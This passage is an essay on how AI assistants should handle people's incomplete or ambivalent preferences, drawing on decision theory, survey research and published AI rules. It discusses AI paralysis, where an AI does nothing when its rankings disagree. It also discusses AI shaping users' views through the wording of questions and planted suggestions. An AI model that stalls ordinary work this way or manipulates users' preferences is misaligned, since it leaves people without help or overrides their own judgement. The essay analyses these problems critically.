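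Suppose the options are a career as a lawyer, which pays better, and a career as a poet, which is more fulfilling. Each gamble gives an even chance of each career, so fulfilment gives no reason to choose either gamble, while money gives a reason to choose the one with the extra dollar. Francis and Gustafsson say that someone who ignores this reason because no final outcome is preferred overall has an "overall-ranking fetish".

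Doody gives a case that is harder for the averaging rule to handle. A die replaces the coin, and the boxes could contain the following.

| Roll | Larger box | Regular box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or 2 | Skiing + $1 | Beach |
| 3 or 4 | Beach + $1 | Skiing |
| 5 or 6 | Skiing | Skiing + $1 |

This table illustrates the structure he describes. The larger box gives the better prospects, since the only difference is that it offers the beach with a dollar where the regular box offers the beach without one. But you would never prefer the larger box's contents to those of the regular box, and on a 5 or 6 you would prefer the regular box's contents. Doody finds it implausible that choosing the regular box would be irrational.

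Francis and Gustafsson reply that a rule requiring people to favour options of this sort leads to circular preferences. Given three gambles over the same outcomes, it can rank the first above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first. Doody avoids this problem by claiming only that people may choose the regular box, but Francis and Gustafsson think his reasons would also support the stronger rule.

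Averaging has another odd consequence. Suppose you can take a job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of holiday, or toss a coin between a job with $100,000 and 55 days and one with $200,000 and 5 days. The coin toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, so you might prefer the certain job to the gamble without preferring it to either job the gamble could bring. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that people with sufficiently rich incomplete preferences can't avoid this if they accept a standard axiom about gambles. Francis and Gustafsson see nothing wrong with it, since the certain job offers more salary and more holiday than the gamble does on average.

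For an AI that acts for someone over many years, the case for averaging seems stronger than the case against it. Over a hundred choices like the one with the coin, its user would probably get about as many ski holidays as beach holidays whichever boxes it took, but would get a hundred dollars more if it always took the box with the extra dollar. An AI that never took that box could defend each choice on its own, but its user would still miss out on the hundred dollars.

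### When doing nothing takes a side

The cautious rule avoids trading down, but it may leave the AI with very little to do. Suppose a plan raises ten questions about what someone wants, each with a 90% chance that all the admissible rankings agree. If the questions are independent, the chance that the rankings agree on all ten is only about 35%. Even the architect's train journey to see her sister raises questions about money, comfort, the weekend's work and how much she wants to see her family.

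This problem arises in a formal model in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025). The AI in the model can act, defer to a human or do nothing. When the human has several conflicting utility functions, the AI ranks one option above another only if it is better under every function. Otherwise the AI stays undecided and takes no action. But doing nothing is one of the three options and has its own consequences, and the AI has not shown that it is better than the other two.

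If the architect must answer the firm by Friday, an AI that leaves the letter unanswered has in effect chosen free weekends. A doctor who waited for Margo's old and new wishes to agree would let the pneumonia kill her. Yudkowsky sets a lower standard for preventing something than for doing it, which works well when an AI is considering a drastic intervention but poorly when waiting is the irreversible choice.

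His later remark about keeping avenues open is more useful here. Suppose the AI can ask the firm for three more months, at a loss of 1 point whatever the architect then decides.

| | If she sides with ambition | If she sides against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept now | 10 | 2 |
| Decline now | 3 | 8 |
| Ask for three months, then choose | 9 | 7 |

No option is best in both columns, so the cautious rule still doesn't select one. But if 7 counts as good enough in either case, asking for more time is the only option sure to qualify. This version requires the AI to know only what would be acceptable on each ranking, not how a point on one compares with a point on the other. *Partial Preferences for Mediated Bargaining* (Bonatti, Faella and Sauro, 2014) also uses incomparability to keep options under consideration when a decision-maker lacks information. The architect might need time more than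 information, since staying divided for a while may be reasonable in itself.

An AI can't always delay a decision, and delay always has a downside. If the AI kept asking the firm for three more months, and each request lowered the scores by the same amount, the second request would bring them down to 8 and 6, already below what she would accept if she sided against ambition. The fourth would bring them down to 6 and 4. Designers who want an AI to keep options open need to decide when it must stop delaying.

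Small conflicts can be handled more simply. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, suggests that the AI should ignore the places where volitions don't cohere and act elsewhere. For example, it should protect people from being killed but not interfere with their pizza toppings. The page also gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No ranking agrees with all three preferences, so the set of admissible rankings is empty. The formal rule then fails, because every ranking in an empty set trivially puts any option above any other.

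Arbital nevertheless lists several ways to help this person. One could offer all three toppings at once and see which they pick, work out which they would enjoy most, or predict what they would ask for after learning that their preferences were circular. If that prediction varied wildly with the explanation, one could go back to the other methods. One could also let them choose their own toppings and make sure the pizza wasn't poisoned. Refusing to help at all would be worse than any of these. For larger decisions, the most useful suggestion is to check for poison and leave the choice to the person, because the AI then acts only on what is settled. While the architect is still deciding whether to sign the partnership contract, the AI can check it for hidden liabilities, since she would want that check on either ranking.

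### Why optimizers miss these choices

An AI can hold back only if it notices that the person's attitudes leave a gap. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that current AI agents can't notice this, because their designers build them to optimize. A self-driving car's planner, for example, scores each possible path for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, multiplies each score by a weight, and picks the path with the best total. Engineers tune the weights until the car drives well, and nobody claims that the weights express a correct view of how to distribute risk. But, like Armstrong's weighted sum, the total can't represent options as incommensurable.

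The main alternative is Pareto optimization, which removes every option that another beats on all objectives and keeps the rest. Wang points out that this method, though it resembles the rule for admissible rankings, can't distinguish a hard choice from an easy one. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both remain, since eating the cake does better on the objective of having cake. The method also can't distinguish options that someone finds equally good from options they can't rank. Measuring how evenly an AI divides its probabilities between two options doesn't help either, because an even split might reflect equality or ignorance.

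Language models complicate the argument, since they can describe a choice as hard. Wang replies that the models are predicting what a decision-maker would say and have no stake in the options. This seems irrelevant for an AI assistant, which only needs to recognize that the architect is torn. Wang's practical objection is better. Models would have to learn from human answers how being unable to rank two options differs from being unsure or indifferent, and people rarely make that distinction.

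Training often removes the distinction by making people choose. Benavoli and colleagues model someone with two utility functions who settles each forced choice by weighting them, with weights that vary a little between occasions. With the architect's scores, the partnership wins if the first ranking gets more than about 46% of the weight. If her weighting hovers around that point, she will choose the partnership on some days and free weekends on others, although she will never choose A-minus over A. She will look irrational to an AI that assumes she has one utility function. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the AI is also certain of what she wants, it will never do best by deferring to her. Letting people answer that they can't compare the options removes this problem.

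Newer evidence suggests that language models do have trouble recognizing gaps. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested leading models on problems in which the stated preferences were incomplete or no solution existed. The models systematically failed to tell problems that had a determinate answer from those that did not, even when they only had to verify an answer. The problems with no solution came from theories of collective choice, so they don't directly test whether a model can recognize one person's ambivalence. But a model that misses a gap in preferences written out for it will probably also miss one it has to infer from a diary.

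Wang's own proposal shows that the limitation isn't inherent in AI. A designer could give the AI several scoring rules with slightly different weights and have it form a preference only when they all give the same result. The designer wouldn't need to find the correct weights, but would have to choose their range. If the weight on the architect's first ranking runs from 0.4 to 0.6, some rules favour the partnership and others don't, so the AI recognizes a hard choice. If it runs from 0.5 to 0.7, they all favour the partnership, and the AI accepts it without hesitation. Widening the range makes paralysis more common, but narrowing it hides real conflicts.

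Once the AI has recognized a hard choice, Wang sees three ways to proceed. It can hand the choice to a human, pick arbitrarily, or revise its own objectives until it has a preference. Handing over the choice is impractical for a self-driving car in traffic. Picking arbitrarily is fine for a choice between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, provided the AI then sticks with its pick rather than swapping it for something worse. But picking arbitrarily seems wrong for Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Wang thinks the student could, by deliberating, make himself into someone who preferred one of the two.

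Wang leaves open whether AI agents should have the same ability, because it might make them more accountable for their choices but also harder to control. The ability would be of little use in an AI acting on one person's behalf. If the architect's AI revised its objectives until it preferred the partnership, she would still be as divided as before, and her assistant would now favor one of the options.

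## Asking people who may have no view

Handing a hard choice to the person seems the most respectful of the ways Wang describes for an AI to proceed, because the person, rather than the designer, fills the gap. An AI can't defer to patients who can't answer, such as Margo, but it can ask the violinist and the architect. However, people often answer a question even when they have no view.

### What a question is worth

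Suppose the violinist's AI could book her a showy solo. The booking is worth 10 to her if she endorses her desire for admiration and −10 if she disowns it, and the AI thinks these are equally likely. Not booking is worth 0. If the AI books without asking, the average result is 0. If it asks first and books only when she endorses the desire, the result is 10 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 5. Asking is worth that 5 minus the value of the time and attention she spends answering.

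M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give the general formula. The value of asking question *a* after a conversation *h* is

*V*(*a* | *h*) = E[ max E(*U*(*y*) | *h*, *a*, *o*) ] − max E(*U*(*y*) | *h*),

where *o* is the person's answer, *y* is what the AI then does, *U* measures how good that is for the person, and each maximum is over the AI's options. The outer average runs over the possible answers. The formula subtracts the best result the AI can expect without asking from the best it can expect with an answer. For the violinist, these are 0 and 5.

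Asking is less useful when the AI is already fairly sure of her attitude. If the chance that she endorses the desire is 90%, asking adds only 1. If the trouble of answering counts as 2, the AI should ask only when the chance is between 20% and 80%. Unreliable answers also make asking less useful. If she misreports her attitude one time in five, the value of asking when the chance is 50% falls from 5 to 3.

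All this assumes that she has an attitude and the AI doesn't know what it is. If she has never considered the matter, the wording of the question may determine her answer. Suppose she would say yes 80% of the time to "Would you like the recognition you deserve?" but only 20% of the time to "Do you want to depend on applause?" An AI that gave every yes a value of 10 would expect 8 from the first question and 2 from the second. It would therefore choose the flattering question, although it couldn't learn from either answer what she thought beforehand.

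Helping her form a view might be good for her. But the AI would then be influencing her, and the 5 would no longer measure the value of learning a fact. The AI also needs to know what the booking is worth if she still has no view after being asked, and first-order fallback and exclusion give different values. An AI that defers therefore needs another default for people who can't answer.

### A dialogue that builds a reward model

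Some designers accept that people form preferences while they talk, and try to use this. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that interviews one person and turns the conversation into a reward model, which scores an AI's behaviour so that training can favour high-scoring behaviour. Developers usually train a single reward model on many people's ratings instead.

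The person starts by naming a value, such as respect. The system has already grouped similar examples of recorded behaviour, and it shows the person the most typical example from each group. The person explains whether the behaviour was respectful. A language model then guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others they could consider. The person says which of these matter and why. If this changes their view, they judge the examples again.

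Once the person says their view is stable, the system turns to a second pool of examples. The language model uses the whole conversation to estimate the probability *p* that a new example is respectful and the probability *q* that it is disrespectful. Its uncertainty is 1 − |*p* − *q*|, which is highest when *p* and *q* are equal. The system shows the person the most uncertain example to judge, adds the answer to the conversation, and can repeat this until the uncertainty is low enough. The finished reward model is the language model together with the conversation, and it approves new behaviour when *p* is larger than *q*.

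Blair and colleagues ran the system on the language model gpt-3.5 and tested it with two groups from the University of Waterloo. To save time, they took each person through each stage only once. In the first study, 21 people judged whether a computer-controlled farmer behaved respectfully while gathering apples and rubbish among other farmers' orchards. In the second, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. After the dialogue, everyone labelled 50 more scenarios, and the researchers checked how well each method predicted labels it had not been given.

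| Method | Respect | Car dilemmas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| The person's explained examples, without the dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Small neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respect give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50%. People disagreed so much about respect that pooling their labels was useless. They agreed more about the car, and there both networks beat the dialogue. Blair and colleagues present it as an advantage that the dialogue needed only four to six examples per person, but in the car study it took 18 minutes on average, while labelling all 50 scenarios took 12. With nine people, the 12-point gain from reflection is very uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 points.

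The gain in the respect study is firmer, but the dialogue may have either brought out what people already thought or given them a view they didn't have before. If it gave them a view, they could have applied it to the 50 scenarios, and the reward model could have predicted their labels well because it had the transcript. Blair and colleagues report that the system's suggestions "actively shaped" people's definitions of respect. Several participants began with a simple rule, such as staying in one's own orchard, and revised it after seeing the alternatives. Because everyone labelled the scenarios after the dialogue, the accuracy figures can't show which explanation is right.

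Researchers could separate the concerns people already had from those the system's suggestions created by having people label some scenarios beforehand and by varying the suggestions at random. Suppose the system suggests to half the participants that a respectful farmer clears rubbish before picking apples. If only that half later cares about rubbish, the suggestion probably created the concern. Asking everyone again a month later would show whether it lasted.

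Some of this shaping is surely welcome. A person who dislikes an answer their own rule gives has learned something about their values, and on Lewis's theory the attitude that counts is the one they would have after vividly imagining such cases. But someone might also adopt a suggestion because it sounds thoughtful. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, an experiment on interviews about social media feeds, participants frequently echoed the interviewer's suggestions, and some copied and pasted them. More people preferred the interview's feed to one built from their own description (48%) than the reverse (29%), so the suggestions were often useful, but this result doesn't show whether people held those preferences before the interview.

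Blair and colleagues also asked people to judge a machine's behaviour, not their own desires. To use the method for endorsement, an AI might describe a few weeks in which the violinist's wish for admiration determined what she played, and ask which of those weeks she was glad of. She would know much more about them than the students knew about the farmer, but she would also have more to lose if the AI talked her into an opinion.

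### Opinions on laws that don't exist

Survey researchers have long known that people express opinions they don't hold. The political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who were asked the same policy questions several times between 1956 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with 10 in 20 if they had tossed coins. The answers to one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electric power, almost perfectly fitted a simple model in which some people never changed their minds and the rest answered at random. According to the biographical article *Philip Converse*, he called such unstable views "non-attitudes" in a 1970 essay.

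If the same model held for the typical question, 30 people in 100 would have a stable view, and half of the other 70 would repeat their answer by chance. So 65 people would give the same answer twice, but 35 of them would have no view. If an AI asked the violinist again after a year and heard the same answer, it should be only a little more confident that she meant it.

Converse found that people who had raised a subject themselves elsewhere in the interview answered the standard questions about it much more consistently, which suggests that the questions alone don't explain other people's inconsistent answers. An AI could use the same sign. If the violinist has complained several times, without prompting, about how much reviews matter to her, her answer about admiration deserves more trust than if the AI had brought it up. People also know their own desires better than they know electricity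 policy, so their answers may be steadier than Converse's figures suggest, though few have ever had a reason to ask whether they want to want admiration.

Other researchers have asked about invented laws, on which nobody could have an informed opinion. In experiments at the University of Cincinnati, George Bishop and his colleagues found that about a third of people would give an opinion on one. That fell to about one in ten when interviewers first offered them the chance to say they had none. Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, attribute much of the effect to pressure from how interviewers asked the questions and handled "don't know" answers. The polling company YouGov later repeated the experiment in Britain. Jones reports in *The Spectator* that 18% offered an opinion on a nonexistent Public Affairs Act.

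These answers still carry some information. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans about real but very obscure legislation, and concluded that people guessed what it was about and then answered sensibly based on their guess. Someone who has never thought about liposuction might likewise answer from her views about vanity or surgery, and her answer would be fair evidence of those views. An AI would go wrong only if it recorded a settled objection to liposuction and held her to it after she learned what the operation involved.

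People who guess are also sensitive to wording, since the question is their only clue. *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions* reports experiments on the USA Patriot Act, a real law that most Americans knew little about. Simple changes to the wording, content and response options greatly changed the opinions people reported. Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals have the same weakness.

### When employees had to choose

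Unlike these surveys, *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) examines a question whose answer had consequences for the person. Until November 1997, a large American financial company gave new employees 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join its retirement savings plan. Only about 5% failed to return it. The company then switched to a telephone system, and new employees stayed out of the plan unless they called to join.

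The company made the change for administrative convenience, which gave Carroll and colleagues a natural experiment. They compared 2,231 people hired in the first seven months of 1997 with 2,349 hired in the same months of 1998.

| Time since hiring | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 3 months | 69% of those who had to choose had enrolled, against 41% of the others |
| 24 months | The gap was 17 percentage points |
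| 42 months | The gap was 5 percentage points |

This was not a randomised trial, and the company improved the plan in several ways when it introduced the telephone system. Carroll and colleagues argue that those improvements should have raised enrolment in the later group, so the effect of the form was probably larger than the measured difference.

The most interesting result for an AI is that the later group took about 30 months to reach the enrolment rate that the earlier group had reached in three, but did reach it. After adjusting for age, pay and other characteristics, Carroll and colleagues also found that people who had to choose immediately picked savings rates similar to those the others reached after 30 months, and that their choices were no more haphazard. If the form had only made people give arbitrary answers, the others would have been unlikely to arrive at similar rates without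 it. The form seems mostly to have brought forward a decision that people would have made anyway.

Many of them probably already had a view but lacked an occasion to act on it. In a separate survey that Carroll and colleagues cite, two-thirds of households recognised that they were saving too little. Evidence from another company suggests that a reminder alone would not have been enough. The researchers mailed a survey about saving to 1,503 employees there who were not in the plan. Of the 123 who replied, and so had thought about the plan, 3.3% joined within four months, compared with 3.7% of those who didn't reply.

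In Carroll and colleagues' model, forced choices work best when people put things off and differ widely in what suits them, while a well-chosen default works better when people know little. The researchers think employees know roughly how much they should save but not how to invest it, so a company could require a choice of amount but set a default for the investments.

A similar division would suit an AI. The architect can probably say how many weekends she is willing to lose, because she has lived through both busy and quiet months. She may have no idea whether she would endorse having a senior partner's ambitions, and filling in a form by a deadline would not help her find out.

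### When language models ask

Recent research on language models has mostly dealt with a simpler problem, in which the person knows what they want but has left part of it out. Models often handle even this badly. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that they recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models tended to settle on one interpretation and give confidently wrong answers. When told to ask, they either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help.

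Li and colleagues therefore train models in both when and how to ask, with a separate reward for each skill. One reward depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed model assigns to the correct answer. The other depends on whether the request was ambiguous. *CLEAT* (2026), another training method, produced an agent that asked before answering 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and clear instructions, it correctly judged whether to ask in 83.95% of cases. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed substantially in how well they judged this, so a high rate is poor evidence that a model asks at the right moments.

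Asking more questions can even do harm. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied agents that question a simulated user before writing software, and found that extra questions can waste the user's effort and fill the agent's context with irrelevant or unusable details. *LHAW* (2026) compared several models from 2025 on tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked most often. On one set of programming tasks, its success rate rose by 22 points, to 91%, when it could ask questions. But on a set of office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro gained the most per question while asking in only 18% of trials.

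M R and colleagues trained a small model to ask questions that recover missing details. They took detailed descriptions of images, hid some of the details, and let the model question a simulated user who had the full description. They rewarded the model for the share of hidden details it recovered. In a test with 76 people and 456 sessions, users came closer to a target image with the trained model than with the untrained one, and they answered fewer questions.

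These results support asking when a person has an attitude that the model doesn't know. They provide little evidence about missing attitudes, because the researchers built in a hidden answer for the model to find. A model trained this way isn't rewarded for noticing that a person has no view, and if a real user makes up an answer to be helpful, the model will treat it as a view the user already had.

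Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, study the problem more directly. They asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI's help, and questioned them about each of ten features. People could answer directly or first ask for examples or an explanation. Nobody answered all ten questions directly. People went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation.

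Saracay and colleagues then tested five leading models with simulated shoppers who could form some preferences only after seeing examples or explanations. The typical conversation contained six to ten questions, depending on the model, and no explanations. No model led its shoppers to the right item more than 56% of the time. These results are a good reason to train models to explain as well as ask. If the violinist has never thought about admiration, hearing how other musicians have lived with it may help her more than answering five questions.

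But even this benchmark gives each simulated shopper a target item, which fixes the correct preference for every feature. With the 25 real people, any written preference counted as success. If someone came to want a V-neck because most of the examples were V-necks, the study would still count that as forming a preference, even though the examples had planted it. A better test would include users who have no preference about some features, and would show different examples to similar people. A model should score well only if it leaves those missing preferences alone and its choice of examples doesn't determine what people end up wanting.

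### Asking now, leaving the act to the person, or waiting

An AI can defer to the violinist in three ways. It can ask her now whether she endorses her desire for admiration. It can tell her that the solo is available and leave the booking to her. Or it can wait until she forms a view.

Asking now is best when she probably has a view, the AI can't guess it, and a mistake would matter. Asking often would be a burden, since the average dialogue about respect took 16 minutes, and covering a hundred desires at that rate would take about 27 hours. But the conversations need not be unpleasant. People whom the language model interviewed about their feeds reported slightly less frustration than people who wrote a fuller description unaided, and no more mental effort.

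Asking also gives the AI the most room to manipulate her through its phrasing. The AI could reduce the risk by presenting both sides in the question and offering "I've never thought about it" as an ordinary answer, as the Cincinnati interviewers did when they offered "no opinion" first. Developers can check for the problem by asking similar users differently worded versions of the question and comparing their answers.

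Leaving the booking to her avoids the question. She needn't tell a machine what she thinks of her own motives, and the AI doesn't suggest an answer. But she may act on whichever desire is strongest that day. For a desire she has never judged, the result is much like first-order fallback. If she privately disowns the desire, deferring to her can be worse than asking. Owen, for example, gets no help if the AI merely leaves him to start the next video. The telephone system at Carroll's company deferred to people in this way, and many stayed out of a plan they later joined. The AI can also still influence her through the order in which it lists her options or the number of steps each one takes.

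Waiting suits the violinist whose friend's remark has just started her wondering, because it takes none of her time and doesn't push her toward either view. Suppose there is a 60% chance that she will reach a view this month, with either view equally likely, and that the solo will still be available. Waiting is then worth 3, minus whatever is lost through the delay. Asking someone with a settled view is worth 5, but she doesn't have one yet. If she reaches no view, the AI has gained nothing and needs to do something else.

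Delay can be expensive. The company matched at least half of what its employees saved, up to 5% of their pay, so those who took two years to join lost money they could easily have had. An AI that waits should therefore set a date for raising the subject, and raise it sooner if the offer is about to expire.

However the AI defers to the violinist, she may sometimes answer "I don't know". She might mean that she has never considered the question, that she is torn, that she doesn't understand it, or that she would rather not discuss it. The AI could ask one follow-up question to find out which, since people can often report feeling both ways even when they can't say which feeling should prevail. If she is torn, the AI should try to keep both options open. If she has never thought about the question, the AI can offer to explain why it matters or drop the subject. It shouldn't press her for a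 yes or no, because that kind of pressure is part of why people give opinions on laws that don't exist.

"You decide" is a different answer, because it gives the AI permission to act. She might say it out of trust, indifference or fatigue. Either way, she has expressed a preference about who should choose, like the preferences some patients in Earp's proposal have about how much to involve their families. The AI still doesn't know whether she endorses her desire, so it must use another default. It should tell her which option it has chosen and make the choice easy to reverse.

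Even then, she may take the AI's choice as a recommendation, as employees do with the default investments in their retirement plans. For one evening's concert this hardly matters. If the architect says "you decide" about the partnership, the AI would do better to ask the firm for more time than to accept or decline for her. If the violinist lets the AI book the solo, it should record only that she permitted that booking, so that it doesn't later cite her tired reply as proof that she wants to be someone who loves applause.

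## What AI assistants' published rules say about reliance

Companies that run AI assistants already need a default, because most users never say which of their desires they endorse. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publish the rules they want their models to follow. Both sets of rules appeal to what a person would think on reflection. People's reliance on the assistants is a good test of how that works. A florist who asks for a short program to total her orders gets what she wants, but she still can't write the next one herself, and she may never have considered whether she minds.

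### Anthropic's test for reliance

In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, in which case Claude can just supply it. That changes if the person does want to learn, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on Claude isn't in their interest. For example, if someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while also caring whether they have support elsewhere.

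As written, Anthropic's test has Claude predict by default what a silent user would endorse. In the coding example, prediction and first-order fallback both give the florist her program. They differ when there is evidence about her attitude. Suppose she asks for a small change to the program every morning and grumbles about having to ask. She hasn't disowned anything, so fallback would have Claude keep making the changes. Under Anthropic's test, Claude should also consider whether she would rather be able to make them herself.

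Someone who "may not want to learn" may have no attitude toward learning or may have decided against it. The florist gets the code either way, but an offer to teach her would go against her view only if she has decided she would rather spend the time on flowers.

We can't tell which desires someone endorses from the arrangements they endorse, as with the people who wanted to use their phones less. A man could be glad that he wants to learn programming and still endorse having Claude write this week's code because his daughter is ill.

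The clause about a person's interest adds a second standard. A retired man might happily endorse having Claude write all his letters to friends, even if it leaves him lonelier. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make their own decisions and also to care about their long-term well-being, but it gives no formula for weighing the two, so Claude has to judge how much to say to the man.

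### OpenAI's limit on prediction

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the Spec's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. On its own, this value could be a reason to teach the florist whether she asked or not. But OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, and she intended to get a program.

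*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage most relevant to missing attitudes. OpenAI wants its model, GPT, to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully. For example, GPT can point out that a user might regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user may eventually decide as a decision they have already made. OpenAI worries about a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

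Prediction therefore has a smaller role than in Anthropic's test. GPT uses it to decide when to raise a question, and the user's answer then determines what GPT does. If nothing suggests that the user would object to their own request, GPT carries it out. The default for a silent user is thus close to first-order fallback, except that GPT defers to the user when it has doubts.

Suppose GPT estimates a 70% chance that a user would, on reflection, rather write the code himself. A system that acted on the more likely attitude would withhold the code and start teaching him. Under OpenAI's rule, GPT could mention that he might want to try it first, but it would still give him the code if he wanted it. He would lose a few seconds if the prediction was wrong, but he might dismiss the suggestion even if it was right, as Owen would probably dismiss a reminder to stop scrolling.

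OpenAI had explained this restraint before the rewrite in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal but not one its models should pursue autonomously. They should follow instructions, within limits, even when some people disagree with the result. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on Claude's character. He also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. The angry email seems to be one of these, since hardly anyone would object to a brief warning before it is sent.

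In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) reports that users and the companies that build products on GPT can change most of the Spec's rules. A coding school could therefore tell GPT to give only hints. If the florist used the school's app, she would get a lesson, and the school would have chosen that default for her.

### Three users

The florist is the easiest of three cases. The second is a trainee programmer who told his assistant in March that he wants to improve. On a Friday afternoon in May, he asks it for a function that reads a log file.

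Under Anthropic's test, the trainee's wish to improve counts against simply handing him the function. The test doesn't settle whether Claude should give him hints, explain the code while writing it, or finish the job and offer to go through it on Monday. OpenAI wants GPT to use past conversations and memories as evidence of what people intend. But according to Mowshowitz's summary, GPT should not overgeneralise from a user's history or let it override the details of a request. Under these rules, the trainee should get his function, probably with an explanation.

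The case is harder if he said in March, "Don't give me the answer, even if I ask." That is like setting a limit on an app. Friday's request may come from the desire he wanted the assistant to resist, or he may have changed his mind. An assistant could remind him of what he said and ask whether it still applies. But if he says no at five o'clock with a deadline at six, it would still be unclear whether he has changed his mind or is giving in to that desire.

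The third user is a biologist who wants to learn to program but also wants to stop caring about learning it, because she feels guilty every time she lets the assistant write something. If that is all she wants, she disowns her desire to learn, as the unwilling addict disowns his craving, rather than being ambivalent about it. An assistant that targeted her reflective preferences would write her code and drop the lessons. An assistant that noticed only her wish to learn would teach her instead of writing the code, and would add to her guilt.

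Suppose instead that she also wants to keep caring, because she admires colleagues who can build their own tools. Then there may be no single answer to what she would endorse on reflection. She might be content to rely on Claude if she had let the ambition go, but unhappy about it if she had recommitted to it. Under OpenAI's rule, GPT may not pick the likelier outcome and act as though she had chosen it. It still has to give her a reply today, and code with short notes that she can read or skip would serve her well enough either way.

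| User | What the rules settle | What they leave to judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Florist, no view on learning | Both models may supply the program | How much evidence of discontent should prompt an offer to teach |
| Trainee, wants to improve | Both should take his wish into account, and GPT should still respect the details of his request | Whether to explain, give hints or leave the lesson for later |
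| Biologist, ambivalent | GPT should not act as though she had decided | Which of her wishes today's answer should favour |

These rules are aims that the models may not meet. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals, and OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

### What people lose by relying on an assistant

The best evidence on the trainee's situation comes from a randomised experiment in Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, published in early 2026. Fifty-two mostly junior programmers completed tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and the gap was largest on questions about debugging. The assistant group had finished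 the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

This is a bad trade for the trainee. The florist would also have done worse on the quiz, but she may have no use for what it measures. Claude would waste her time if it treated everyone like the trainee. If it treated everyone like her, the trainee would learn less while believing he was getting practice.

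How people used the assistant also seems to have mattered. Participants who handed over most of the coding tended to score below 40%, while those who asked for explanations or asked conceptual questions tended to score 65% or more. These groups were very small, and people chose their own approach, so the better scorers may have been keener to learn. Still, the pattern is a reason to think that code with an explanation could preserve much of what the trainee wants. Participants took the quiz straight after the task, so it shows that they learned less in one session, not that experienced programmers lose skills over years of relying on AI.

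Later research on a different kind of reliance bears on whether users' silence means they are content. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied people who treat language models as all-knowing authorities on personal questions, such as whether to quit a job. In 68,000 prompts from public datasets, this use grew between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger users. The researchers also analysed 140,000 prompts from 52 people who donated their histories. They were often unaware how much they used AI this way, and expressed dissatisfaction once they saw the analysis.

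That is an average of about 2,700 prompts each, far more than anyone could remember, so their earlier silence was poor evidence that they approved. Their dissatisfaction is harder to interpret, because people who donate their chat histories may be unusually concerned about AI, and an analysis that sorts their questions into types of reliance could itself suggest that something is wrong. An assistant could be more neutral with the florist, for example by mentioning that she has asked for forty changes to her program since the spring and letting her decide whether that bothers her.

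### Judging reliance afterwards

Instead of predicting what people would endorse, one could wait and see what they do endorse. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make this one of several constraints on an AI that influences people's preferences over time. They write τ for a whole course of events, including the state of the world, the person's beliefs and preferences, and what the AI did. The person's preferences at the end, at time *T*, are θ*T*. The measure is

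*J*(τ) = *D*(τ; θ*T*),

where *D* is how dissatisfied the person is with τ when judging it by their final preferences. It is high if they would prefer some readily available change to what happened, and low if they stand by it. The AI's way of acting passes if *J* stays below a chosen tolerance. The AI still aims at the person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, and the constraint rules out ways of pursuing it that the person would later reject.

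Judging by momentary satisfaction avoids guesswork, but it would give the wrong result in two cases. The trainee may resent being made to struggle on Friday and be grateful a year later, or he may enjoy the quick answers and come to regret them.

But the assistant can shape the later self who does the judging. The table gives invented scores for how dissatisfied the trainee would be with two versions of his year, one in which the assistant teaches him and one in which it writes his code.

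| Who judges | The assistant taught him | The assistant wrote the code |
| --- | --- | --- |
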